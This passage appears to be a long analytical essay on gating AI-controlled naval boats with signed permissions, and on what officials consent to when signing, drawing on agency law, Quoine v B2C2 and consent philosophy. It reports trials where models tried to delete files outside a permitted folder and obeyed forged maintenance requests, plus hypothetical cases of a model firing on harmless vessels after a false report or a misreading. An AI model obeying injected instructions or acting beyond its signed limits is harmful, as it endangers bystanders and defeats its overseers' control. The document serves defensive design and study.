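The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder. Leong's gate refused every attempt, and no file outside the folder was deleted in any trial. In 34 of the attempts, the command named a symbolic link, an entry inside the folder that leads to a place outside it. A check that looked only at the text of the path would have allowed all 34, but Leong's gate checked where each link led.

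A boat's gate would similarly have to check the boat's position throughout a pursuit as well as the command that starts it. The command "follow vessel 14" contains no forbidden location, but obeying it would take the boat out of its permitted area if vessel 14 left that area.

The gate gave no protection against unwanted deletions inside the permitted folder. In 42 trials, a record with a valid code contained a request for such a deletion while the software held a valid permission for that folder, and the models carried it out in 31. This rose to 36 of 42 when Leong raised a limit on output length that had cut off some of Claude's commands. The gate worked as designed, since its rules did not distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones. In 1988, Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

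Leong says the trials test whether the checks work correctly and do not estimate how well they would resist a determined attacker.

### Why a gate is easier to prove correct than a model

Developers could train the model to respect the limits itself, but whether it does so can depend on how a message is worded. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-5.5 never deleted files when a forged message contained conspicuous markers such as "OVERRIDE". When the message was a calm maintenance request with no claim of authority, the model tried to delete them in 84% of trials. A gate that requires a permission produces the same result for both messages.

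The idea of using a simple checker to control an untrusted program is much older than language models. A well-known example is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They wanted the core of an operating system, the kernel, to run small programs from strangers safely. Their method works as follows:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
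2. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy on every possible run.
3. The kernel derives from the program's code the exact statement that the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof step by step, and the kernel runs the program only if every step is valid.

Finding the proof can be hard, but checking it is easy. The check took one to three milliseconds for the network filters that Necula and Lee tested. The kernel doesn't need a signature or have to trust the author. If someone alters the program, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy. The proof shows that the program obeys the policy, which a signature does not, but it doesn't show who wrote or approved the program.

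The boats' model cannot come with such a proof, since nobody can verify all its possible responses or formally define "hostile intent". A gate therefore uses only part of the idea. The model, like the stranger's program, can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, and only the checker has to be correct. But the gate checks actions one at a time during the mission, while proof-carrying code is checked before it runs. Rajagopalan and Rao compare their system of signed prompts to fail-stop processors, in which reliable checks surround hardware that may fail.

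A gate is easier to verify because a proposed action has only a few fields, each with a defined range. The check t ≤ t_end treats every possible time the same way, so one short argument covers them all. The core of AuthGuard-R has about 1,800 lines of code, which an engineer can review in full.

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that their design is sound against an attacker who controls the model and every unsigned input:

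Adv_auth ≤ Adv_forge + Adv_coll

The left side is the attacker's chance of getting an unauthorized action past the gate. The right side is the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same digest, and both are negligible. In the proof, if the operator never signed the mission that the gate accepted, the attacker must have forged a signature or found such a pair. If the operator signed it, the gate could accept an unauthorized action only by deciding wrongly whether a belongs to Π_M(s, t).

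The theorem assumes that the gate never makes this mistake, so it is a proof about the design, and the 1,800 lines of code could still contain errors. The code passed all 16 of the researchers' tests. A navy could also commission a formal proof of the code itself, which is realistic because the rule the code has to follow is exact.

Leong's gate was supposed to reject records more than 300 seconds old, but it mistakenly accepted one dated ten minutes in the future because the record's age was negative. Leong fixed this by also rejecting any age below minus five seconds. The fault was in one place, and a reader can see that the new rule handles every date correctly.

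### What a correct gate can still let through

A gate can compare a vessel's class with a signed list, but another system has to determine the class. Even position, which is relatively easy to measure, can be wrong, as it was for the robot that confused two rooms. If the officials sign the rule "use force only against hostile vessels", the gate has to rely on a perception system, probably another trained model, to classify vessels as hostile.

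When few vessels are hostile, even a fairly accurate perception system can lead the gate to clear force mostly against harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 vessels approach the zone and ten are hostile. If the system recognizes 95% of the hostile vessels and wrongly labels 2% of the others as hostile, it flags about 9.5 hostile vessels and 19.8 harmless ones. About two thirds of the vessels that the gate clears for force are then harmless, even though the gate applies the rule correctly every time. The officials can replace "hostile" with conditions that sensors measure more reliably, such as speed, distance and the number of warnings, but harmless vessels sometimes meet those conditions too.

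A broad permission can allow harmful actions even when the sensors are right. "The water cannon may be used against any vessel in the zone" covers a ferry with engine trouble as well as an attacker. If someone misleads the model about the ferry, the gate will allow the model to use the cannon on it, just as Leong's gate allowed deletions inside the permitted folder. The payments defense had the same weakness, since its consistency checks accepted accurate shopping carts that resulted from a false claim. Narrower permissions reduce the risk but take longer to write, and a model that helps write them can extract the requirements incorrectly.

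Permitted actions can also add up to something that nobody would have permitted. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued in a June 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that checking each action in isolation misses harm that comes from the sequence. AuthGuard-R's definition has this gap because it treats a sequence as authorized whenever each action in it is. For example, if every boat is allowed to hold its position anywhere in the area, twenty boats could line up across a harbor entrance and close it without any of them taking a forbidden action.

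The officials can reduce this problem by adding totals to the state that the gate checks, such as the number of boats near the entrance or the number of times they have used the water cannon. A total for the whole fleet requires the boats to share information, which they can't do reliably under jamming. The officials could instead divide the total in advance. A fleet limit of 40 uses becomes two per boat, which each boat can enforce without radio contact. But a boat under repeated attack may run out while the others have uses left. Totals also cover only the combinations that someone thought of before signing.

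### Permissions that narrow during a mission

A signed permission doesn't have to stay the same size until it expires. Rajagopalan and Rao designed one that can only shrink as agents pass a task along. If A stands for what a policy allows and D for what it forbids, the new task gets

A_new = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_new = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

The three policies belong to the original task, the tool and the organization. An action is possible only if all three allow it and none forbids it. Suppose a lead boat has permission to use a radio, a horn and a water cannon, and asks another boat to take over. If the fleet's rules allow all three but the second boat's equipment policy allows only a radio, a horn and flares, the second boat may use only the radio and the horn. Each such request can only keep or remove permissions, so no chain of them can add a power that the officials did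 not sign.

In the June essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli recommends that an autonomous system pause before a grave action and abort it unless someone confirms in time that it has the authority to proceed. Many systems under human supervision instead proceed unless someone objects, so a fast system can finish acting before its supervisor understands the situation. Oktenli would let a system gather sensor data or change position on its own, but require a person to approve a strike that risks irreversible harm. The check would sit outside the model, ideally tied to hardware that the system does not control.

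In August, Oktenli took up the question of when a lost permission should return, in another essay for the Modern War Institute. Suppose a weapon loses its permission to attack because jamming has made its navigation unreliable. If the permission returns with the first clear signal, an enemy can decide when the weapon may fire by switching the jammer on and off. Oktenli's answer is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. If q(t) measures the quality of the evidence and θ is the minimum, the rule could be:

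- withdraw the permission at time t if q(t) < θ
- restore it at time t only if q(u) ≥ θ for every time u from t − τ to t

The waiting period τ would depend on the weapon and the mission. Suppose an enemy jams a boat for nine seconds out of every ten. Without a waiting period, the boat regains its permission six times a minute, at moments the enemy chooses. A 30-second waiting period prevents this because no gap in the jamming lasts that long. Oktenli also suggests requiring independent evidence or an operator's confirmation, and tying a restored permission to the sensor data, target track and model version that justified it, so that the permission lapses if any of these changes before the weapon fires.

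An enemy could respond by jamming constantly, which would keep the weapon from ever attacking. Oktenli acknowledges this and proposes that the weapon lose only the permissions that depend on the damaged evidence. A jammed boat might still watch, follow and report a vessel. This limits the loss, but boats needed to defend a ship could still be unable to fire when it is attacked. The two essays are one researcher's opinion, without test results, and do not describe current US policy. Oktenli notes that Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask an operator if it cannot stay within its limits on time, area and other conditions, but does not set out how lost permissions should return.

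Annett and Giordano want to build the commander's intent into the software in advance, so that it guides every step. They describe an agent's activity as a spectrum A(f), in which slow components represent lasting goals and fast ones represent reactions to events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each component to produce the system's actual behavior, S(f). This is harder to use than a gate because the article doesn't explain how to measure the "frequency" of a decision, and because a weighting that makes an action less likely gives an approver no definite limit to sign.

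Pilots of autonomous aircraft worry instead that strict limits could waste what the machines are good at. Traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact, so any surprise suggests a fault, but an autonomous aircraft may do something unexpected that is also correct. Drawing on experience as a test pilot, Search (2026) warns in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that operators who treat every surprise as an error will turn an expensive program into "just another drone". Search proposes a manual that rates each task by how difficult it is for the machine, expresses the risk as a probability, and takes into account how much attention the operator can spare.

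A gate is compatible with much of this, because it allows any surprising action within the limits. It also blocks good actions outside them. If a boat's model proposes leaving the area to rescue the crew of a sinking vessel, the gate blocks the move until enough officials sign an exception, and a boat without radio contact cannot request one. The officials could include rescues in the original permission, but then anyone could draw a boat out of the area with a convincing false distress call.

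## What the approver of a signed prompt has consented to

Suppose a boat turns its water cannon on a harmless vessel, and the navy holds an inquiry. The signature on the mission file is valid, and the gate's log shows that the action was within the signed limits. The inquiry can prove which file the officials approved, but it still has to decide whether they consented to what the boat did. Whether they knew enough for their consent to be valid and who should pay for the damage are separate questions.

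### Five answers and three cases

In the three cases below, the signed limits allow the water cannon to be used inside the permitted area against any vessel that has had two recorded warnings. Neither the limits nor the mission file specifies an AI model.

In the speedboat case, a contractor replaces the boats' AI model overnight without telling the officials. The next day, a speedboat ignores two warnings and heads straight for one of the boats, which uses its cannon. The officials had discussed using force in exactly this situation when they drafted the order, but in rehearsals the old model had always moved the boat away and warned again.

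In the radio case, the boats run the approved model. A stranger imitating the coastguard reports that an approaching launch carries explosives. After the launch ignores two warnings, one of the boats uses its cannon against it, but the launch is carrying only passengers. An experienced officer would also have believed the message. The officials had not thought of false reports, and no rehearsal included one.

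In the trawler case, the boat has the approved model and accurate information. A trawler with a dead engine drifts into the zone and doesn't answer two warnings. The model treats the silence as a sign of hostile intent and uses the cannon, which no sensible officer would have done. The model had made this mistake in 6 of 300 rehearsals of the encounter. The officials had received a test report with that figure but had not read it.

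Five answers are possible, and no two of them agree on all three cases. "Yes" means that the officials consented to the use of the cannon:

| What the officials consented to | Speedboat (changed model) | Launch (false report) | Trawler (misreading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bytes of the file | No | No | No |
| The outcomes they foresaw | Yes | No | No |
| The range of behavior shown in tests | No | No | Yes |
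| Any action within the stated limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever a delegate reasonably decides | No | Yes | No |

The signature proves only which bytes the officials approved, but they consented to more than the bytes, because they signed so that the boats would act. If a boat correctly stopped an attacker, they could hardly say they had never approved any use of force.

If officials consent only to what they foresee, a careless official consents to less than a careful one. By this standard, their consent would also cover the speedboat, even though nobody had approved the model that made the decision.

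The answer based on tests has the odd result that, in the trawler case, the officials approved any failure that testers found and reported but none that testers missed.

Limits give the clearest boundary, but under them the trawler counts as approved when the mission file allowed force only against hostile vessels. The delegate answer is closest to how people usually treat orders. It depends on judging what is reasonable, and on the view that the officials chose a particular delegate.

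### Consent under a description

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that people consent to specific propositions describing limited aspects of a situation, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related propositions. Philosophers call this property referential opacity. By this reasoning, officials' approval of a file does not automatically extend to whatever follows from it.

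In the radio case, the officials might have agreed that a boat may use its cannon against a vessel that the coastguard reports as carrying explosives. The boat identified the passenger launch as such a vessel. The vessel named in the report was the passenger launch, so hitting one meant hitting the other. But the officials could have consented to force against "the vessel named in the report" without consenting to force against "the passenger launch".

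The same is true of consequences. If C(p) means that an official consents to p, then

C(p) and (p ⟹ q) do not together imply C(q)

A person can believe the axioms of geometry without believing every theorem that follows from them, because some theorems are hard to find. Similarly, an official who approved a deterministic boat's weights, settings and mission file has not consented to an attack on the trawler, even if those three things and the sensor readings together make it certain that the boat will attack.

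Taken strictly, this reasoning would leave almost nothing permitted, because every action has countless features that nobody thought about. Neil Manson's *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a patient who lets a clinician take blood. The patient doesn't know that the syringe was made in Scotland. The patient did not agree to a Scottish syringe, but the clinician has done nothing wrong by using one.

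Manson solves this by distinguishing agreeing to an action from permitting it. A patient needs to know only the features that make the action require permission, such as the fact that an injection punctures the skin, and not that the syringe was made in Scotland. The scope of consent then depends on what the person intends to permit and on background norms that determine which features matter. A patient with a phobia of Scottish goods can make the syringe's origin matter by mentioning the phobia.

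On the boats, the color of the target vessel is inessential to the official's consent, like the origin of the syringe. Whether the vessel is hostile is essential, like the puncture, because force against a harmless vessel needs a justification that the mission file doesn't give. The identity of the model could be either. An official who considers it essential can settle the matter by writing it into the file, as the patient with the phobia did by speaking up.

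Manson's account covers people who waive their own rights and may do so for any reason. It sets aside institutional approvals such as building permits, where officials get their power from a role and have to follow set criteria. The officials who sign the mission file are closer to those who issue building permits. They can authorize the boats on the navy's behalf, but they can't waive the trawler crew's right not to be attacked. The account is still useful for deciding which facts about an action an approval has to cover.

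### Intentions or evidence

Manson gives the approver's intentions a large part in setting the scope. Alexander, Hurd and Westen go further in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, holding that consent is a mental attitude that can change what is permissible even if nobody communicates it. This view protects people's control over their own consent, but it is hard to apply to a threshold signature. Suppose three officials sign the mission file, one with the narrow reading of "hostile intent" in mind, one with the middle reading and one with the broad reading. If an action needs the consent of all three, only actions that fit the narrow reading have it. The boats' crews ashore couldn't tell this from the file, and with a scheme such as FROST, the signature wouldn't even show whose intentions to ask about.

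Tom Dougherty (2021), in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, argues that the scope depends on evidence about how to interpret the consent. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes Dougherty's central rule, the Due Diligence Principle. An action A by Y falls within the scope of X's consent at a given time if and only if

1. X has given consent and has not revoked it;
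2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that X intends the consent to apply to Y doing A;
3. the evidence that Y would have after making proper inquiries also supports this interpretation.

The public meaning of a person's words can therefore determine what they consented to, even if they privately intended something else. In an example from Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, a host tells a guest to bring their dog, believing it is a golden retriever. The dog is a Labrador, but the host's consent still covers it.

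In the boat cases, Y is best understood as the people who run the boats, since a model can't justify itself to the officials. The speedboat case fails the third condition. The contractor could have asked whether the approval extended to a new model, and the officials would probably have said no because they had relied on rehearsals of the old one. The trawler case fails the second condition because "hostile intent" does not normally cover silence from a drifting vessel.

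The radio case is closer. The evidence might show that the officials wanted the boats to act on coastguard warnings. But the amount of evidence needed depends partly on the stakes, and a false warning could cost lives. A principle based on evidence of the officials' intentions may therefore exclude the launch, even if an experienced officer would have made the same decision as the boat.

Ichikawa objects that the principle confuses two duties. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor is unsure what the patient meant. Under the principle, the patient's consent doesn't cover the biopsy until the doctor investigates, and it may cover it afterward even if the patient does nothing more. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that the patient consented from the start and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. Dougherty had already treated the duty to investigate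 as separate in *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (2018), a paper on sexual consent.

The difference would matter if the officials really had intended to allow any competent model. In Ichikawa's view, the contractor's replacement would then be within their consent, although the contractor still did wrong by not asking. In Dougherty's later view, the replacement would be outside their consent if the evidence left their intention unclear.

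Woodard objects that the principle is hard to apply. People have to weigh conventions, past dealings, the stakes and how difficult it would be to ask, then decide which interpretations are reasonable. The two sides of a dispute will often disagree about all of these. An inquiry into the boats would face this difficulty unless the officials had recorded their judgments on these points before the mission.

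### Acts inside and outside a delegate's authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces rules from an influential summary of US agency law, which covers how far one person's authority to act for another extends. The principal is the person who delegates, and the agent is the person who acts for the principal. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the action.

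This authority covers acts that the principal's instructions name or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's goals. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house. One clause can also put a whole contract outside the agent's authority. In another example, an agent has authority to sign a contract for some rare books, but if the seller adds a clause that sends the principal's old bullying claims to arbitration, the agent has no authority to sign it and the contract does not bind the principal.

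An AI model is not an agent in this legal sense, because an agent has to consent to the role. The rules are still a developed version of the delegate answer, and they explain its results in the three cases:

- An agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. By analogy, a contractor whom the officials hired to run one model could not hand their approval to another.
- Courts judge an agent's interpretation in light of the circumstances the agent knows about. A reasonable mistake can therefore stay within the agent's authority, as in the radio case.
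- If the agent doesn't know of any special meaning the principal gives to a phrase, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it. The model's tendency to read silence as hostile doesn't meet that standard.

An agent's unauthorized acts can also bind the principal. If the principal's conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, the agent has "apparent authority" and can bind the principal. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The navy could therefore be liable for the attack on the trawler even if the officials never consented to it.

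### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about contracts that two programs had made without any person seeing the terms first. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software that its director, Boonen, had programmed to offer ether at about 10 bitcoins each if the exchange had almost no other orders. This was far above the market price, and Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely.

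In April 2017, Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several of its systems. Its trading program, which normally supplied most of the orders on the exchange, developed problems, and the exchange was left with few orders. Quoine's platform then closed two customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

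Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about or should have known about. Neither side knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Four of the five looked to the programmer, reasoning that a deterministic program does what its programmer designed it to do, so one can infer the programmer's state of mind from its output. They asked whether Boonen had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and had set it to exploit such a mistake.

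The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this and held that the contracts stood, although Quoine won its appeal on a separate breach of trust claim. The majority also counted what a programmer learns later, so a programmer who discovers the other side's mistake and leaves the software running to profit from it can't rely on having been ignorant at the start.

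The majority added that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts. The judges compared this with *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a man bought oats from a sample and later complained that they were new, not old. A buyer's belief that oats are old does not release the buyer from the contract unless their age is a term of it. Similarly, the officials who signed the mission file may have assumed that the boats' model would stay the same. The file didn't mention the model, so a court that reasoned this way might treat their belief as an assumption and not as part of what they approved.

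Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought it artificial to judge a trade by what a programmer had in mind months earlier. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the actual circumstances. Boonen had given his own answer the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The trades could be reversed without harming anyone who had relied on them, so Mance would have let Quoine undo them.

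The majority's approach is hard to apply to a learned model because nobody chose the rule behind its decision. An investigator can ask Boonen why the price was 10 bitcoins, but no one can explain in the same way why the boats' model treated the trawler's silence as hostile. The company's engineers trained it on a huge collection of text, the contractor chose its settings, and the navy's staff wrote the mission file, but none of them decided how it should treat a silent trawler. Even if the model were deterministic, no programmer's reasons could explain the decision.

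The trial judge had expected this difficulty. He said the relevant knowledge for a kitchen blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, while for a robot or trading program it is the programmer's. He thought the law would have to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

A court could instead look at what the people who tested and deployed the model knew. In the trawler case, the testers knew how often the model made this mistake, although they didn't know why. If the officials learned the error rate after signing and left the boats running, the majority's point about later knowledge would apply to them. In the radio case, neither the testers nor the officials had considered a false report, so the court would have little knowledge to examine.

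Mance's test works without a programmer, since it depends on how a reasonable person would view the result. It gives a clear answer for the trawler but would be less useful for a speedboat that ignores warnings, because experienced officers disagree about such cases. His remedy also requires a reversible transaction, and the navy can't reverse an injury or a sinking.

### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL model law

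The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Countries can copy it into their own legislation, with or without changes. It explicitly covers non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that explains each article.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The person doesn't have to know about the individual operation, and can't disown the action solely because the result was unexpected. The article leaves the legal consequences, including liability, to other rules.

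Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with surprises. The other party to a contract cannot rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The article starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output, then makes an exception. It covers programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but still produce a surprising output. The guide explains that the first condition concerns what the party could reasonably have expected, not what it actually expected.

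The drafters also considered a general rule for deciding what a person intends or knows when a system acts without review. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They omitted the rule because national laws and situations vary so much, and left the question to judges.

The model law applies only to contracts, but its distinction between whose action something is and whether they could have expected it is useful for the boats. All three uses of the cannon would be the navy's actions under a rule like Article 7. Under a rule like the first condition of Article 8, the attack on the trawler would count as something the officials could reasonably have expected because it was in the test report, even if they hadn't read it. That may be a good reason to hold them responsible for ignoring the report, but it doesn't show that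 they agreed to the attack.

### Whether open-ended approval is consent

A defender of the officials' signature could say that all consent is open-ended. Manson points out that someone who lends a car doesn't know where the borrower will turn left. People who donate samples to a biobank, which stores biological material for research, can permit studies that nobody has planned yet. Their consent is still limited to research, so it doesn't allow the biobank to sell the data or give it to the police.

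Commercial law also accepts approval of a range of acts. The judges in *Quoine* cited a 2007 English case about insurers whose software issued policies automatically. The insurers were bound by policies they did not yet know about, because they had set the criteria for issuing them. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can consent to a specified type of act, rather than to each act separately, if acts of that type could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

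People also knowingly accept risks. Suppose the officials had read the test report and signed anyway. At a failure rate of 2%, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 100 independent encounters with drifting trawlers is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The officials could not call the first such attack a complete surprise, but accepting a risk is different from permitting the harmful act. A patient who accepts a 2% risk of infection has not given the surgeon permission to cause one. Similarly, the officials would have consented to running a system that sometimes makes this mistake, while their order still forbade the mistake itself. The answer based on tests does not distinguish accepting the risk from permitting the act, which is why its "yes" in the trawler case seems wrong.

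The opposing argument is that someone who approves an unknown range of behavior has agreed to very little. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a similar "scope problem" with personal data. A person may agree to the collection of their data, but a generative model can turn it into countless new works that the person could not reasonably have foreseen. A car owner knows roughly what cars do, and shared customs fill in the rest, but there is no such shared understanding of what a language model might do with the phrase "hostile intent". If the officials can't name anything that "whatever the boats do under this file" would exclude, it is hard to say what they have agreed to.

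Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of openness. Approval can be definite while leaving much open inside a boundary, as the biobank example shows, but the approver has to be able to say where the boundary is. For the boats, signed limits on actions set part of that boundary. The mission's purpose sets another part, which rules out attacking a harmless trawler even if the limits allow it. Tests then estimate how often the system will cross the part that software can't enforce.

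The most defensible answer therefore combines several of the five. The officials consented to operating a particular system, for a stated purpose and within stated limits, at the level of risk shown in the test evidence they received. Their consent does not cover the speedboat case if they identified the system by its model. The attack on the trawler breached their order, and it was also a risk they accepted if they had accepted the reported failure rate. The radio case remains unresolved until someone establishes whether the officials meant the boats to act on unconfirmed reports.

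### What a definite signing record would contain

The officials could remove most of this doubt by signing a fuller record. *Consent as a compositional act*, a paper on medical data, divides consent into the people who give it, the specific thing they consent to, and the people who receive it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that delegation to an AI agent should likewise define who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. For the boats, the record might look like this:

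| Part of the record | Example entry | Effect on the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Names of the approvers, and of the unit that may operate the boats | Shows whom the contractor had to ask |
| Model | Name, version and digest of the weights | The replacement model has no approval |
| Settings | Digest of a file with the number format, sampling rule, templates, tools and any added prompts | A change of settings has no approval either |
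| Purpose and terms | Keep vessels out of the zone; silence or drifting alone is not hostile intent | The attack on the trawler breaks the order |
| Limits | Two warnings; no force based on a radio report that no sensor or officer has confirmed | The attack on the launch is outside the limits |
| Test evidence | 6 mistaken attacks in 300 rehearsals with a drifting trawler; no rehearsals with false reports | Shows which risks testers measured and which they did not |
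| Accepted risks | Whether the approvers accept the trawler failure rate, and any conditions | Separates a reported failure from an accepted one |
| Expiry | 18:00 on a stated date, or earlier if a listed event occurs | Ends the approval in all three cases |

An official can't tell from a digest which model it identifies, so the official relies on the model's name and test report. If staff enter the digest of the wrong model, the official will have consented to the model described by the name and report, while the software enforces the use of a different one. Before the official signs, someone other than the staff who prepared the record should therefore check that the testers used the model with that digest.

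The test evidence should give the number of runs as well as the failure rate. Six failures in 300 independent runs is a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.7% to 4.3%. An official who accepts a 2% risk has not thereby accepted a risk of up to 4.3%.

The officials also need to see the rules that the software will enforce. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) classifies how AI agents turn a user's statement into permissions. Some systems apply the user's policy exactly as written, while others have a model predict the permissions from the request. With the second method, the officials could again be approving a model's interpretation of their order, so the record should contain the final rules, with examples of actions those rules allow and forbid.

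Under the *Restatement*, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. Human delegates can often recognize this, but the officials can't rely on the boats' model to do so. Besides setting an expiry date, they would have to list in advance the events that end their approval, such as a ceasefire, a new model or six hours without radio contact. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several agents work together, one may continue, assuming that consent is still in effect. A boat out of contact will not receive a message withdrawing approval, so its approval has to lapse by itself.

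Withdrawal also can't undo what an agent has already done. In an example from the same paper, an agent shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, but the first restaurant still has the address. A boat that uses its cannon a minute before its approval expires has acted under that approval, and the officials can't undo what it did.

A record this detailed takes time to write, and some entries will still need interpretation. "Confirmed by a sensor" could mean a clear image of explosives or only a radar track in the reported position. The officials could define that term too, but the definition would use other words that need interpreting, so at some point they have to rely on a shared understanding with the people who run the boats.
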